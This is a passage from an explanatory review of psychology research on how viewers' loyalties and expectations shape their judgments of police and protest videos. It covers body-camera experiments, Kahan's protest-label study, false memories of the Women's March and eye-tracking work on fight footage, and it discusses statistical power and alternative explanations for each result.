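If footage leaves less room for prior attitudes, identification with the police should affect judgments less among people who watch an arrest than among people who read about it. To test this, Sommers fitted a line for each of the four kinds of evidence, showing how judgments of the deputy rose with identification. The steeper the line, the more kindly people who identify with the police judge him compared with people who don't. The interaction test checks whether the slopes differ by more than chance would explain. It doesn't compare the heights of the lines, so it wouldn't detect an effect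 of video that made everybody equally harsher on the deputy.

The table below gives the slopes, with standard errors (a measure of their uncertainty) in brackets. The last column gives the probability of seeing differences at least this large if the four slopes were really equal. Researchers usually look for a probability below 0.05. The "inferences" were less factual judgments, such as whether Stogner was probably armed.

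| Judgment | Video | Opposed accounts | Neutral account | Deputy alone | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | 0.16 (0.07) | 0.16 (0.08) | 0.30 (0.08) | 0.40 (0.07) | 0.050 |
| Inferences | 0.30 (0.10) | 0.33 (0.12) | 0.50 (0.11) | 0.56 (0.10) | 0.22 |
| Fairness | 0.42 (0.13) | 0.37 (0.15) | 0.41 (0.14) | 0.68 (0.12) | 0.31 |
| Overall conduct | 0.30 (0.14) | 0.50 (0.16) | 0.77 (0.15) | 0.64 (0.13) | 0.11 |

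Identification with the police predicted every kind of judgment in every group, including the group that saw the video. A tendency to give strong answers cannot easily explain this, because on several items people who identified with the police leaned against the average answer. For instance, most people across the four groups thought the deputy had hit Stogner, but those who identified with the police were less inclined to say so.

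None of the four interaction tests was statistically significant, though the one for facts came very close. Sommers then compared video with each written alternative separately. Identification mattered significantly less with video than with the deputy's account alone when people judged the facts, and significantly less than with the neutral account when they judged his overall conduct. But she made twelve comparisons, and neither result would remain significant after a standard correction for that many tests. Video had no clear advantage over the opposed accounts on any measure.

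The comparison with the deputy's account may be the most important in practice, because when an officer kills someone, the officer's version may be the only one a jury hears. Video also seemed to help most in this comparison, with a slope for facts of 0.16 for video and 0.40 for the deputy's account. But Sommers added the deputy's account group later in the same week, so she did not randomly assign people between it and the other groups. When she left it out, her conclusions did not change, and video had even less of an advantage.

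Sommers used two neutral accounts, and the result depended partly on which one people read. When Sommers analysed them separately in the appendix, the slope for judgments of the deputy's fairness was 0.70 among readers of one account and 0.07 among readers of the other. Only about 30 people read each account, so the difference may be partly due to chance. Still, how someone describes an arrest may matter as much as whether people read about it or watch it.

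### What 60 people per group can show

With about 60 people in each group, Sommers could show that identification mattered, but she had little chance of finding a moderate difference in how much it mattered. For facts, the difference between the slopes for video and the neutral account had a standard error of 0.10. For a study to have a four in five chance of detecting a difference, the true difference must be about 2.8 times its standard error, or 0.28 here. The slope for the neutral account was only 0.30, so video would have had to remove nearly all of the influence of identification.

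If video halved the influence of attitudes to police, that would be a good reason to buy cameras, but Sommers would have had only roughly a one in three chance of detecting the effect. She would have needed about 210 people per group to raise that chance to four in five. For fairness, she could easily have missed the effect even if video removed the influence completely.

Sommers estimated that video reduced the slope for facts by 0.14, or nearly half, compared with the neutral account. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −0.06 to 0.34, so the data are consistent with anything from a slight increase in the slope to the removal of the whole effect. She concluded that video was probably no worse than written testimony, and left open whether it was better.

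### Video and certainty

Sommers also asked how confident people were that the deputy had acted reasonably or unreasonably, and how hard it would be to change their minds, and combined the two answers into a measure of certainty. The video's effect on certainty depended significantly on how strongly people identified with the police (p = 0.004). Among people one standard deviation above the average for identification, those who watched the video were 0.8 to 1.1 points more certain than those who read one of the written accounts. Among people one standard deviation below the average, the video made no clear difference, though viewers were if anything slightly less certain.

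It isn't obviously a mistake to feel surer after seeing an arrest than after reading about it, but it is unclear why only people who identified with the police did. Sommers considered whether such people are less comfortable with ambiguity, but that would not explain why they were more certain only when they had seen the video. She worried that footage might make these viewers harder to persuade in a jury room. However, she didn't observe any juries, and her result comes from one clip and roughly 60 people who watched it.

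People may also fail to notice how their attitudes affect them. Jones, Crozier and Strange (2018), in *Objectivity is a Myth for You but Not for Me or Police*, describe a "bias blind spot" in how people view and remember criminal events, where they think they are less prone to bias than others. Police training does not necessarily produce agreement. In *The ruling from the field stands*, a study of how officers interpret body-camera footage, officers differed over parts of the same incidents. Some still regarded the images as self-explanatory, a form of naive realism, while others thought citizens would need context to understand them.

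### When the footage contradicts the officer

Sommers gave people either a video or a written account, but jurors and newspaper readers often get both. Jones, Crozier and Strange (2017), in *Believing is Seeing*, studied what happens when the two disagree. Their two experiments, with 408 and 947 people recruited online, used six minutes of real body-camera footage. In it, an officer has come to a hotel to remove a drunk young man, who rambles and won't cooperate. The officer eventually hits him with a baton until he is on the ground.

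In the written report, the officer claimed that the man had struck him and was carrying a knife, but the footage showed neither. The researchers had invented the knife and added it to the real report, and all 43 people in a separate check agreed that no knife appeared in the video. Participants read the report, watched the footage, or did both in either order. They then answered six multiple-choice questions. Some of the answer choices, such as that the man had a knife, matched only the report.

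People who only read the report chose about 3.5 of these false answers on average, and people who only watched the footage chose fewer than 0.5. People who did both chose around two, whichever they did first. The footage therefore removed much of the report's effect, but not all of it. But Jones and colleagues asked people what they concluded, not what they remembered seeing, so someone who chose the knife may have falsely remembered one or trusted the officer about something the camera missed.

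Identification with the police, measured on nearly the same seven-item scale, had a small effect on these answers. Each extra point went with 0.16 more false answers out of six in the larger experiment and an estimated 0.10 more in the smaller one, where the link was unclear. Identification affected opinions of the officer much more consistently. In the larger experiment, each point raised his rating by 0.55 on a nine-point scale covering how forceful he was and how responsible he was for escalating the situation.

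People who identified with the police also gave the report more weight. They were more likely to call it consistent with the footage. They were also more likely to say that the footage had not changed their minds if they read the report first, and that the report had changed their minds if they read it second. This suggests that attitudes to police affect both how people interpret what they see and which source they believe when two conflict.

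### How everyone can move while the gap remains

Footage can still change minds. In July 2015, Ray Tensing, a University of Cincinnati police officer, shot a driver, Samuel DuBose, in the head and said that DuBose's car had been dragging him. Tensing's body camera footage appeared to contradict his account, and a grand jury quickly charged him with murder. As Sommers noted, the prosecutor said that without the video he would probably have believed Tensing.

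The baton experiments show how video can lower ratings of an officer without changing polarization. The average identification score in the larger experiment was about 5. By the estimates of Jones and colleagues, two people with scores of 6 and 4 would rate the officer at about 7.2 and 6.1 out of 9 after reading the report alone. If they watched the footage instead, both ratings would be 1.7 points lower, at about 5.5 and 4.4. That drop is larger than the 1.1-point gap between the two people, but the gap stays the same.

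They have also ended up on opposite sides of the midpoint of 5. Both would have favoured the officer after reading his report, but after watching the footage only one does. If they had to vote, the video would have made them disagree, even though it moved them by the same amount in the same direction. The example assumes that footage affects both people equally, as Jones and colleagues did in this part of their analysis. When they tested a similar assumption for the false answers, it held in the larger experiment. In the smaller one, identification seemed to matter more for people who read the report and then watched the footage.

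A study of average opinion can find a large effect of video without showing whether viewers' opinions moved closer together. In June 2019, Kevin Mullinix, Toby Bolsen and Robert Norris randomly assigned nearly 3,000 people to receive a news article, a video, both or neither. The coverage concerned one of two real cases in which police used force against a minority civilian, who died in one case and survived in the other. According to the University of Kansas article *Police use of excessive force influences core beliefs of civilians, study shows* (2020), such incidents increased support for body cameras and changed people's beliefs about excessive force and their attitudes to the police. Some participants only read about the case, so the overall result isn't evidence of the effect of video in particular.

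The experiment also complicates any study that treats attitudes to police as fixed. A person's identification score may partly reflect the videos of police they have already seen, including the study's own clip if researchers measure the score afterwards. Sommers had some protection against the clips' influence. In her first study, a random part of the sample answered the police questions before the clips and the rest answered them afterwards, and the results were similar. In her second, everyone answered them first.

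### Prosecutors before and after body cameras

The best evidence that footage can narrow a gap comes from prosecutors, who watch it as part of their work. In the discussion paper *Learning About Police Bias*, Harrington and Shaffer (2026) studied prosecutors in North Carolina, who normally learn about an arrest from the officer's written report. Once the local police have body cameras, prosecutors can check the report against the recording. One told the researchers that he puts the report on one screen and the footage on another.

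Counties in the state adopted cameras at different times from 2014 onwards. Harrington and Shaffer compared changes in imprisonment in counties that had just adopted them with changes over the same years in counties that had not. Local records suggested that the timing depended mainly on funding, and imprisonment trends had been similar in the two groups before adoption, so the cameras are a plausible cause of the differences that followed. The rate at which courts sent Black residents to prison fell by 10.5 per cent, while the rate for white residents did not change significantly. The gap between the two rates shrank by about 14 per cent. Changes in arrests explained only about a sixth of the fall for Black residents, and the rest came from later changes in charging, dismissals and sentencing.

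Harrington and Shaffer surveyed 203 prosecutors in 2020 to find out whether they had changed their minds, and matched most of them to the cases they had handled. The survey asked about beliefs only once, so the researchers had to infer change by comparing prosecutors with different amounts of exposure to cameras. Greensboro, for example, adopted cameras in 2014 and Raleigh in 2018. A Greensboro prosecutor hired in 2014 had therefore worked with footage two years longer than one hired in 2016, while Raleigh prosecutors hired in those same years had equal exposure. Comparing the two cities allowed the researchers to separate the effect of footage from the effect of job experience.

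Each extra year of exposure raised the share of racial disparities that prosecutors attributed to biased perceptions of Black defendants' conduct by 4.4 percentage points. It also lowered by 4.5 percentage points the share of cases in which they felt certain what the defendant had done after reading the police report, though the evidence for this effect is weaker (p = 0.09). Prosecutors with more exposure were no more likely to be liberal or to support affirmative action, so a general shift in politics probably doesn't explain the result. Harrington and Shaffer calculated that this kind of learning accounts for about a quarter of the cameras' effect on the racial gap in imprisonment. They assumed that prosecutors' beliefs cause the disparities in their cases, which they admit may be "heroic".

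They also compared prosecutors who trusted police reports with those who doubted them. Before cameras, prosecutors who more often felt certain after reading a report had larger racial disparities in their cases than colleagues whose cases came from the same pool. After cameras arrived, disparities fell for everyone and converged on a level that only the most sceptical prosecutors had reached before. A prosecutor's trust in the police then mattered less. Sommers looked for this effect but could not establish it.

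Cameras may have had this effect without changing how anybody interprets a video. As Harrington and Shaffer point out, officers who know a camera is running may write more accurate reports, which makes it less risky to trust those reports. Officers can also often watch the footage before they write. Anderson et al. (2025) describe a study in which people who reviewed footage changed their reports to include only the details the camera had shown. A prosecutor who compares such a report with the video will find few contradictions, mainly because the report summarizes the video.

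Harrington and Shaffer measured sentences, which depend on much more than what a prosecutor sees. They also did not show two prosecutors the same recording and ask what was on it. Their results are therefore compatible with those of Sommers and Jones, whose viewers each watched no more than three incidents and had nothing at stake. A North Carolina prosecutor in the survey handled about 400 cases a year, and the defence lawyer received the same footage and could use it to challenge a careless reading.

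Prosecutors also had specific claims to check against the footage. One recalled an officer who justified a stop by saying that a man had made "furtive movements", when the video showed him just sitting there. A prosecutor who likes the police can see that this claim is wrong, and after enough similar cases may read the next report more sceptically. The people who watched the Stogner clip had no report to compare it with, and Sommers asked them for judgements such as whether the deputy had been fair.

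## Experiments that change what viewers are told

The police studies could only measure how viewers already felt about the police, so other differences between viewers may explain part of the results. Experiments that randomly assign what each viewer is told about the footage avoid this problem. Researchers can vary many kinds of information this way, such as which team a player belongs to, what a crowd is protesting about, or whether a machine or a person made a decision.

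### One protest, two causes

*They Saw a Protest* (Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues, 2012) used this method with a video of a demonstration. Participants acted as jurors in a lawsuit that protesters had brought against the police for breaking up the demonstration. The police said the protesters had threatened onlookers and blocked their way into a building, while the protesters said they had only argued passionately for their cause. Both sides agreed that the video was the key evidence. The jurors had to apply a law against intentionally obstructing, intimidating or threatening anyone trying to enter or leave the building.

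Half the participants believed the demonstrators were protesting against abortion outside an abortion clinic. The other half believed the demonstrators were outside a military recruitment centre on a college campus, protesting against "don't ask, don't tell", the policy that then barred openly gay people from the armed forces.

Kahan's post *I see "They Saw a Protest"*, written for the Cultural Cognition Project, his research group at Yale, describes how the team made the video. They needed a crowd that could pass for people picketing either an abortion clinic or military recruiters, and they couldn't find one in stock footage because the two kinds of protesters tend to look very different. In the winter of 2009, members of the Westboro Baptist Church, a group notorious for its hatred of gay people, came to Cambridge, Massachusetts, and drew many counter-demonstrators. The researchers edited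 usable scenes from 90 minutes of footage into two versions that differed only in what the protest seemed to be about. In a pretest, judges and lawyers believed whichever story the researchers told them.

Kahan and his co-authors chose this case because of a distinction in American free speech law. The government may not punish people because it dislikes their ideas, but it may punish them for a harm unrelated to those ideas. It can prosecute someone for burning a draft card, since it needs the cards to check who has registered, but not for burning a flag, since its reason for protecting flags is what they stand for. Blocking a doorway is a harm whatever the person blocking it believes. But jurors who notice the blocking only when they dislike the cause will end up punishing people for their ideas.

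### How the answers changed

Kahan and colleagues used the same two worldview scales as in the chase-tape survey, but combined them to make four groups. They expected the cause to matter most to egalitarian individualists, who would tend to support both abortion rights and gay soldiers, and to hierarchical communitarians, who would tend to oppose both. They predicted an "inversion" for these two groups and only a "bias" for the other two. The table shows the percentage of each group who said the protesters blocked pedestrians.

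| Worldview | Abortion clinic | Recruitment centre | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical communitarian | 39 | 74 | +35 |
| Egalitarian individualist | 76 | 45 | −31 |
| Hierarchical individualist | 62 | 83 | +21 |
| Egalitarian communitarian | 56 | 35 | −21 |

Among hierarchical communitarians, about four in ten of those told that the protesters opposed abortion saw them block anyone, compared with about three in four of those told that the protesters supported gay soldiers. The two sets of viewers had similar values, watched the same crowd, and were randomly assigned to hear one story or the other. At least a third of hierarchical communitarians would therefore have given a different answer if they had heard the other story.

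The egalitarian individualists' answers shifted in the opposite direction. They were 37 points more likely than hierarchical communitarians to see blocking at the supposed clinic, but 29 points less likely to see it at the supposed recruitment centre. Answers to other questions, including whether the protesters had screamed in pedestrians' faces, followed similar patterns.

The protesters' cause had almost no effect on the sample as a whole. If the four groups were equally large, 58 per cent of all viewers would have seen blocking at the clinic and 59 per cent at the recruitment centre. A researcher who compared only those totals would have concluded that viewers' beliefs about the protest made no difference. The totals are also evidence against the explanation that everyone thinks of clinic protests as rougher than other protests, since all four groups would then have seen more blocking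 at the clinic.

The researchers sometimes described the reversal too strongly. In a passage that The Volokh Conspiracy quoted, they wrote that egalitarian individualists "overwhelmingly dismissed" the claim of blocking at the recruitment centre, although 45 per cent of them accepted it. The cause changed how likely people were to report blocking, but in every group and under both labels, at least one person in six disagreed with the majority.

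Each percentage also describes only one of eight cells (four worldviews under two labels), so even a fairly large sample leaves few people in each. The two biggest changes, the reversals among hierarchical communitarians and egalitarian individualists, would be statistically significant by the usual test with only 16 to 20 people per cell. The 21-point changes would need roughly 35 to 45. The reversals are therefore the more reliable findings, and the exact size of all four changes is less certain than it looks in the table.

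### What the random label proves

Kahan and colleagues assigned the cause of the protest but only measured people's worldviews, so the comparison across each row of the table is an experiment. It shows that a sentence or two about the protesters' cause changed what people with similar values reported, which the chase-tape survey could not show.

The comparison down each column is still correlational, as in a survey, because the experiment varied the label and not the viewers' worldviews. The experiment shows that the label affected hierarchical communitarians and egalitarian individualists differently, but not that their worldviews were the reason. For example, religious belief might explain much of the difference if religious people tend to be hierarchical communitarians and also tend to oppose abortion.

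Even with random assignment, we also can't tell whether the label affected what people saw or how they used words. Two viewers could agree that someone reached the door by taking a longer route around a protester, but disagree about whether the protester "blocked" them, a word that also mattered for the verdict. Whether a protester screamed in someone's face is a little less open to interpretation, so it helps that those answers followed a similar pattern.

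### Wanting and expecting

The Cultural Cognition Project attributes the result to people's unconscious motivation to see threats and obstruction when a protest offends their values. But an expectation could have much the same effect on someone who doesn't care about the cause.

Suppose the video shows a protester standing in front of a door for two seconds as a woman approaches, then cuts to another scene. This shot is twice as likely if the protesters are blocking people as if they aren't. Before watching, one viewer thought there was a 25 per cent chance of blocking at a protest like this, and another thought there was a 60 per cent chance. If both update by Bayes' rule, the first should now think the chance is 40 per cent and the second 75 per cent. If asked whether the protesters blocked anyone, the first will say no and the second yes, even though both gave the footage the same weight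 and both moved towards "yes". They can disagree like this without either of them liking or disliking the protesters.

Expectations could explain the whole table only if the two sides held opposite ones. Hierarchical communitarians would have to expect trouble from gay-rights protesters and good behaviour from opponents of abortion, and egalitarian individualists the reverse. That is quite possible, because people tend to hear about protests from friends and news outlets that share their politics. To test this, the researchers would probably have needed to ask some participants, before the video, how often each kind of protest turns obstructive. If the answers differed as much as the reports of blocking did, there would be little left for motivation to explain.

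Thaler (2020) separated the two more neatly in *The Fake News Effect*, although he used messages rather than video. He asked people for an estimate they thought was as likely to be too high as too low. A source then told them the true answer was higher or lower than their estimate, and they judged whether the source was truthful.

Suppose someone gives such an estimate of the crime rate, and a source that either tells the truth or lies says that the real figure is higher. She thought there was a 50 per cent chance that it was higher, so a truthful source and a lying one were equally likely to say so. The message is therefore no evidence of whether the source is honest, whatever she believed about crime beforehand. If she trusts the source more when its message suits her politics, those beliefs can't be the reason.

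Thaler found that people favoured messages that suited their politics, on topics including crime, immigration, climate change and gun laws. Motivated reasoning therefore remains a plausible explanation of the protest result. But his participants judged whether to believe a source, without any footage that could contradict their judgments.

### False memories of a peaceful march

The percentages in the table show who reported blocking in the Westboro footage, but not whether there was any, so we can't tell from them which group described the protest correctly. Hennessey, Feinberg and Wilson (2021) addressed this problem in *How political partisanship can shape memories and perceptions of identical protest events* by asking viewers about things that were definitely not in their video.

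The study's 351 participants, recruited online, included 109 supporters of Donald Trump. They all watched the same 87 seconds of footage from the Women's March in Washington, held the day after Trump's inauguration in 2017, and then said how many times they had seen various things. Two independent raters had already checked the footage and agreed completely on which of these things it did not show. The table gives the percentage of participants who reported seeing each of those absent things at least once.

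| Not in the footage | Trump supporters | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Misspelled signs | 37 | 20 |
| People in masks | 28 | 22 |
| People breaking windows | 14 | 5 |
| People burning things | 14 | 6 |
| Fights or brawls | 12 | 5 |
| Pets or other animals | 14 | 13 |
| Signs with cartoons | 57 | 57 |

Trump supporters were more than twice as likely as other people to report broken windows, but 86 per cent of Trump supporters reported none. On average, they reported 1.6 of nine unflattering things that never happened, compared with 0.9 among the others. The difference for masks was small and could be due to chance.

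The last two rows help to rule out carelessness. If Trump supporters had simply paid less attention or said yes more readily, they should also have reported more animals and cartoons, but they did not. This check is fairly rough, though, because it relies on only two items.

The answers about cartoons also show how much people were guessing. More than half of each group reported cartoon signs that did not exist, while the average viewer reported only about two of four things that were in the video, which included more than 100 pink hats. People who can barely remember a crowded 87-second montage but have to say how many fights it contained may well rely on what such marches are usually like. Those who expect this march to be rowdy will guess differently from those who expect it to be cheerful.

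As in the police studies, the groups differed more in their opinions than in their reports of events. The gap was about 0.3 standard deviations for reports of the unflattering false events, 0.6 for how extreme the protesters' behaviour seemed, and 1.15 for support for the movement. Hennessey and colleagues suggest that false perceptions made the march look extreme, which reduced people's support for it. But most Trump supporters presumably opposed a march against Trump before watching the video, and that opposition could just as easily have produced the false reports.

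Unlike in the protest experiment, everyone in this study knew roughly what the march was about, and the researchers assigned no labels. Participants differed in how they had voted and in everything that goes along with that. The study adds a standard for judging whether their reports were accurate. At least some of what opponents of a protest report about it is false, and the errors tend to make the protesters look worse.

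### An officer's report of a knife

In their body-camera experiments, Jones and colleagues used footage of an officer hitting a drunk man with a baton. The story they assigned to viewers was the officer's report, which was known to be false. Jones later told The Appeal, in *New study finds body cameras aren't objective witnesses*, that the report described a supposed blow from the man's elbow, and that people relied on the report "to make sense of what they were seeing".

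The report seems to have misled even people who did not identify with the police. Based on the larger experiment, a person three points below average on the identification scale would still have chosen an estimated one and a half or so false answers after seeing both the report and the footage. Such a person has no obvious wish to believe the officer, but may have assumed that an official report is usually right about whether someone had a knife.

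This is the clearest case of an expectation having an effect without much influence from loyalty, since hardly anyone has a political stake in whether one particular drunk man in a hotel was carrying a knife. The protest experiment could not separate the two influences because its two labels appealed to people's values and their expectations at the same time.

People may also have reasoned sensibly in trusting the false report, since an officer could know about a knife that the camera missed. William Crozier, one of the researchers, told Discover that they still needed to find out whether misleading reports make people believe in an unseen knife or remember seeing one. The difference matters in court because a juror who trusted the report could change her mind after learning it was false, while one who remembers seeing the knife has no such reason to doubt it.

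Believing in the elbow is harder to excuse in this way. Viewers might expect the footage to show a blow to an officer wearing a camera, so anyone who accepts that it happened has to assume it was out of frame or too quick to notice. The total number of false answers combines both kinds of mistake, which probably need different explanations.

Outside a laboratory, most people who watch such footage also hear a story about it. *But did they get it "right"?* (2022), an experiment on body-camera footage and hindsight, points out that recordings of the police usually reach the public with headlines and other accounts. In court, the lawyers describe a video in their opening statements before the jury sees it. Park, Feigenson and Cheng (2024), in *Effects of Verbal Framing of Video and Attitudes Toward Police*, recreated that situation with materials from the real murder trial of a police officer.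 Jurors in a trial hear two conflicting stories, each from a lawyer paid to tell it, which might make them more cautious than people who read a single police report.

The report misled people about as much when they read it after the footage as when they read it before. Reading it afterward couldn't change where they had looked, so it must have changed what they remembered, how they interpreted it, or how much they trusted the officer. The people who read the report first could have been affected in all of these ways too, but they could also search the man's hands for a knife while the video played.

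## Where viewers look, and whether that explains the disagreement

Someone who has heard that a man in a video is dangerous may watch his hands, while another viewer watches somebody else. If loyalties direct people's eyes in the same way, two viewers may disagree because they watched different parts of the recording. Psychologists at New York University and Yale tested this by secretly tracking people's eyes as they watched films of fights. Viewers who identified with the police disagreed with those who did not about how to punish an officer, but only among people who had looked at him often.

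### What an eye-tracker records

An eye-tracker shines invisible infrared light at a viewer's eyes and films the reflections. Software uses these to work out where on the screen the viewer is looking. The New York laboratory has used a tracker built into a monitor, so that viewers don't realise anyone is recording their gaze, as Qu-Lee explained in *Mapping Gaze Trajectory & Visual Confirmation Bias in Legal Decision-Making* (2019).

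Eyes mostly jump from point to point and rest at each for a fraction of a second. Researchers call each rest a fixation, but they have to decide how long and how still the eye must be for a rest to count. *Cognitive processes of ingroup favoritism across 20 countries*, an eye-tracking study of how people favour their own group, normally left out gazes shorter than 50 milliseconds.

For a video, researchers also outline each person as an "area of interest" that follows the person as the video plays. They can then count how often a viewer fixates on the officer and add up how long those fixations last. The two measures can differ because ten short glances at the officer can take as long in total as one stare.

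Fights are hard to measure this way because the people's outlines touch. *Violence reduces attention to faces and draws attention to points of contact*, a study of photographs of real social interactions, suggests that viewers often look where people touch. If an officer is gripping a man's wrist, a viewer who looks at the grip could count as watching either of them, depending on where the researchers drew the boundary between them.

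A fixation also doesn't prove that a viewer noticed anything. People often miss unexpected events right in front of them when they are concentrating on something else, a failure known as inattentional blindness. They also tend to overestimate how much they would notice, according to *A survey of what legal populations believe and know about inattentional blindness*. But people can also notice a sudden movement at the edge of their vision without looking straight at it. A fixation on an officer's hand therefore shows that the viewer had a good chance of seeing what the hand did, but not whether the viewer registered a push or took it for an attack.

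### Two police studies and a staged fight

In the first of three studies in *Justice is not blind* (Granot, Balcetis and colleagues, 2014), 152 New York University undergraduates and community members filled in a questionnaire about how strongly they identified with police officers. According to Pacific Standard's *Let's Watch the Video—and Confirm Our Prejudices*, they then watched a muted 45-second video of a real altercation between an officer and a civilian. The researchers chose a clip in which earlier viewers had found it unclear whether the officer did anything wrong. Participants then decided whether to punish him and how severely.

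Granot and Balcetis summarised the results in HuffPost's *More Than Meets the Eye* (2014). Among people who looked at the officer most often, those who identified strongly with the police were much more lenient than those who identified less. People who looked at him less often punished him about equally, however strongly they identified with the police. The same pattern appeared in how incriminating people thought his actions were. According to The New Republic's *Study*, the more often and the longer people who did not identify with the police looked at the officer, the more likely they were to want him punished.

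These viewers chose where to look, so their gaze may have resulted from their opinions. Someone who decides in the first few seconds that an officer is a bully may well keep watching him. In the second study, the researchers randomly told people to focus on either the officer or the civilian (Yale Daily News, *Video evidence not immune from bias*, 2014). Granot and Balcetis describe the same division among the people in this study who watched the officer. They suggested that courts might one day reduce bias by directing jurors' attention.

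This is the best evidence that gaze affects verdicts, although an instruction to watch the officer may change more than gaze. It could suggest that the officer is the one on trial and prompt people to think about whether they trust the police. Random assignment also makes the two groups comparable only when people are grouped by the instruction they received. If researchers group them by how much they actually looked at the officer, those who followed the instruction closely may differ in other ways from those who did not.

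The third study used invented groups instead of the police. Participants took a fake personality test and were told it showed whether they were "Blue" or "Green", but a coin flip decided. They then watched a staged fight between two students, one in a blue shirt and one in a green shirt, and punished them as if they sat on a university disciplinary committee. People who felt strongly attached to their own colour punished the student in the other colour more than people who felt weakly attached did, but only if they had looked at him often.

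In the staged-fight study, a coin toss determined which team people joined, but the researchers only measured how attached people became to their team and where they looked. The study is therefore an experiment on team membership, but its main finding compares people who differed in attachment and gaze.

The first study was also small for the effect that Granot and colleagues were testing, which was that the link between identification and punishment changes with how often people look. By a rough calculation, 152 people give an 80% chance of detecting this change only if the link is about 0.45 stronger among frequent lookers (one standard deviation above average) than among infrequent ones (one standard deviation below). A link of 0.45 would mean that each standard deviation of identification goes with 0.45 standard deviations of leniency. In Sommers's survey, the overall link between identification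 and judgments of an officer's conduct was only about 0.2. For a link of that size to differ by 0.45 between the two groups, it would have to disappear among infrequent lookers and roughly double among frequent ones.

Granot and colleagues reported something close to that. Small studies that detect an effect tend to overestimate it, so the true difference is probably smaller. But a similar pattern appeared three times, which makes it less likely that the whole result is due to chance.

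### Why looking more did not bring agreement

Granot and colleagues found that the viewers who watched an officer most disagreed about him most, which suggests they didn't disagree simply because they missed some of what he did. Watching him closely doesn't seem to have corrected people's attitudes, and may have given them more to interpret in line with those attitudes.

Suppose the officer's arm moves towards the civilian ten times, and each movement could be a shove or an attempt to keep him away. A viewer who trusts the police sees self-defence each time, and one who distrusts them sees aggression. If each viewer notices only two of the movements, their impressions may differ only mildly. If each notices all ten, one sees a patient officer and the other a violent one. They disagree more even though neither has ignored any evidence, because each has used their attitude to interpret ten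 ambiguous movements instead of two.

This explanation depends on the footage being ambiguous. If the video showed the officer punching a man who was lying still, each further look would probably move both viewers toward the same conclusion. Granot and colleagues chose a clip that people could interpret either way, so their result does not show that close watching is useless when a video clearly shows what happened.

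It is harder to explain why identification made so little difference among people who rarely looked at the officer. They saw less of him, so one might expect them to rely more on their existing views of the police. Perhaps they watched the civilian instead and judged the officer by how much trouble the civilian seemed to be causing. They may also have cared less about the police, which would explain both where they looked and why identification had little effect on their verdicts.

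Dan Kahan, who led the chase-tape and protest studies, interpreted the result differently in the Cultural Cognition Project's *Key Insight* (2014). He had assumed that people's loyalties distort their memory of such footage. The eye-tracking results persuaded him that the distortion starts earlier, with "a kind of biased sampling". On his account, people look mostly at whoever they want to find guilty, and so collect more evidence against that person.

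Granot and Balcetis describe disagreement among people who all watched the officer often, including supporters of the police. This result concerns what happens once people are looking, not where their attitudes lead them to look. If people disagreed because police supporters watch the civilian and critics watch the officer, they should disagree less when everyone watches the officer. Differences in where people look could still add to the disagreement, but they can't explain a gap between people who look at the same person equally often.

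### Whether attitudes direct the eyes

Some laboratory experiments support the first part of Kahan's account, at least for simple pictures. In Rajsic, Wilson and Pratt's *Confirmation Bias in Visual Search*, people checked whether a statement about a display was true. They preferred to inspect items that would confirm it, even when a different strategy would have needed fewer searches. They did so less when they had plenty of time to prepare. The items were coloured shapes, in which people had no stake, so this confirmation bias had no obvious motive.

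It is less clear that taking a side has the same effect. Engel and Rahal (2020), in *What the Judge Argues is Not What the Judge Thinks*, gave people an adversarial role in a legal case and tracked their eyes as they studied it. The researchers expected the role to influence how people processed the information, but the data did not support this. However, the number and length of people's fixations on features of the case accurately predicted their decisions. This suggests that gaze can help predict a verdict without revealing which side someone has been told to argue.

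The gaze recordings of Dortmund and Bayern fans also showed no difference between supporters, though few fans took part in that test. *Cognitive processes of ingroup favoritism across 20 countries* provides more support for the idea that attitudes affect where people look. Participants could look up whether another player belonged to their group, and those who liked and identified with their own team more were more likely to do so. But this is a correlation, and in 53 per cent of trials people never looked at the group information.

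Balcetis and her colleagues have since studied who watches the officer and why, but much of this work has appeared only in outline, including two conference abstracts that give no results. *Eyes on Crime* (Qu-Lee, Granot and colleagues, 2019) lists three possible predictors of attention in a community sample of 152 people: identification with the police, how predictable the police seem, and how malevolent they seem. *The Relationship between Attentional Staring and Video Evidence Interpretation* (Qu-Lee and Balcetis, 2023) is about "attentional staring", roughly a habit of keeping one's eyes on one thing instead of switching between several.

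Qu-Lee's CV (2023) lists several related manuscripts that were under review in December 2023. The title of one states that a high arrest rate where people live reduces their attention to the officer. Heavy policing might be expected to produce distrust, so this finding, if it is right, doesn't fit well with the idea that people stare at those they distrust. But the title alone can't settle the question, since people in such areas may differ in many ways, and they may also look away from the officer because they find the scene upsetting or familiar.

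### From gaze to memory and verdict

People don't necessarily judge someone more harshly because they look at them more. *Eye-tracking study shows people fixate longer on female aggressors than male ones* (Dolan, 2025) describes a study in which people looked at female aggressors sooner and for longer than at male ones, but judged the intentions and blameworthiness of the men and women similarly. They may have looked longer at the women simply because they were surprised.

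The link was clearer in Civai, Capraro and Polonio's *The role of attention and frames on third-party punishment and compensation choices* (2025), where people decided how to respond to an unfair act. Those who focused more on the offender's payoff were more likely to punish the offender. Participants in that study were looking at numbers directly relevant to their decision. Gaze at a person in a fight is a much cruder measure, because it gives little indication of whether the viewer was studying the person's face, fists or uniform.

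In the staged-fight study, gaze and memory went together, but viewers chose where to look, so the data don't show that gaze changed memory. Granot and Balcetis therefore went beyond their data when they wrote that eye movements "changed participants' actual memory of events". Seeing the Green student throw the first punch, for example, could make a viewer both remember the punch well and keep watching him afterwards. To test whether gaze changes memory, researchers would have to assign people to watch one fighter or the other and then ask about details of both.

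The studies also don't show that a changed memory produces a harsher verdict. A viewer might decide that the Green student deserves suspension and later remember more of his punches to match. When researchers ask about both memory and verdict after the video, a correlation between the two doesn't show which influenced the other.

Differences in where viewers look can't explain every such disagreement, because the false police report about a knife misled people even when they read it after watching the footage.

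People may also look in the same place and see the scene differently. *Civilian Threat Reduces Distance Perceptions and Officer Punishment in Police Use-of-Force Encounters* (Cárdenas, Jones and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 2,615 people in total. Viewers of the same video judged a civilian to be closer to the officer when the civilian was portrayed as more threatening, or when bystanders testified that he had been close. This is stronger evidence than a correlation between attitudes and answers, because the experiments changed the story without changing the video.

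People who perceived a shorter distance also considered the officer's actions more justified and punished him less. Cárdenas and colleagues tested this link with structural equation modelling, which estimates how well a proposed chain of influences fits the data. The method can't by itself show that the perceived distance caused the verdict. A viewer who had already decided that the officer was in danger might report a shorter distance because it fits that view. The distances were also subjective judgments, so people may have seen the same gap and described it differently.

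### Watching the same footage again

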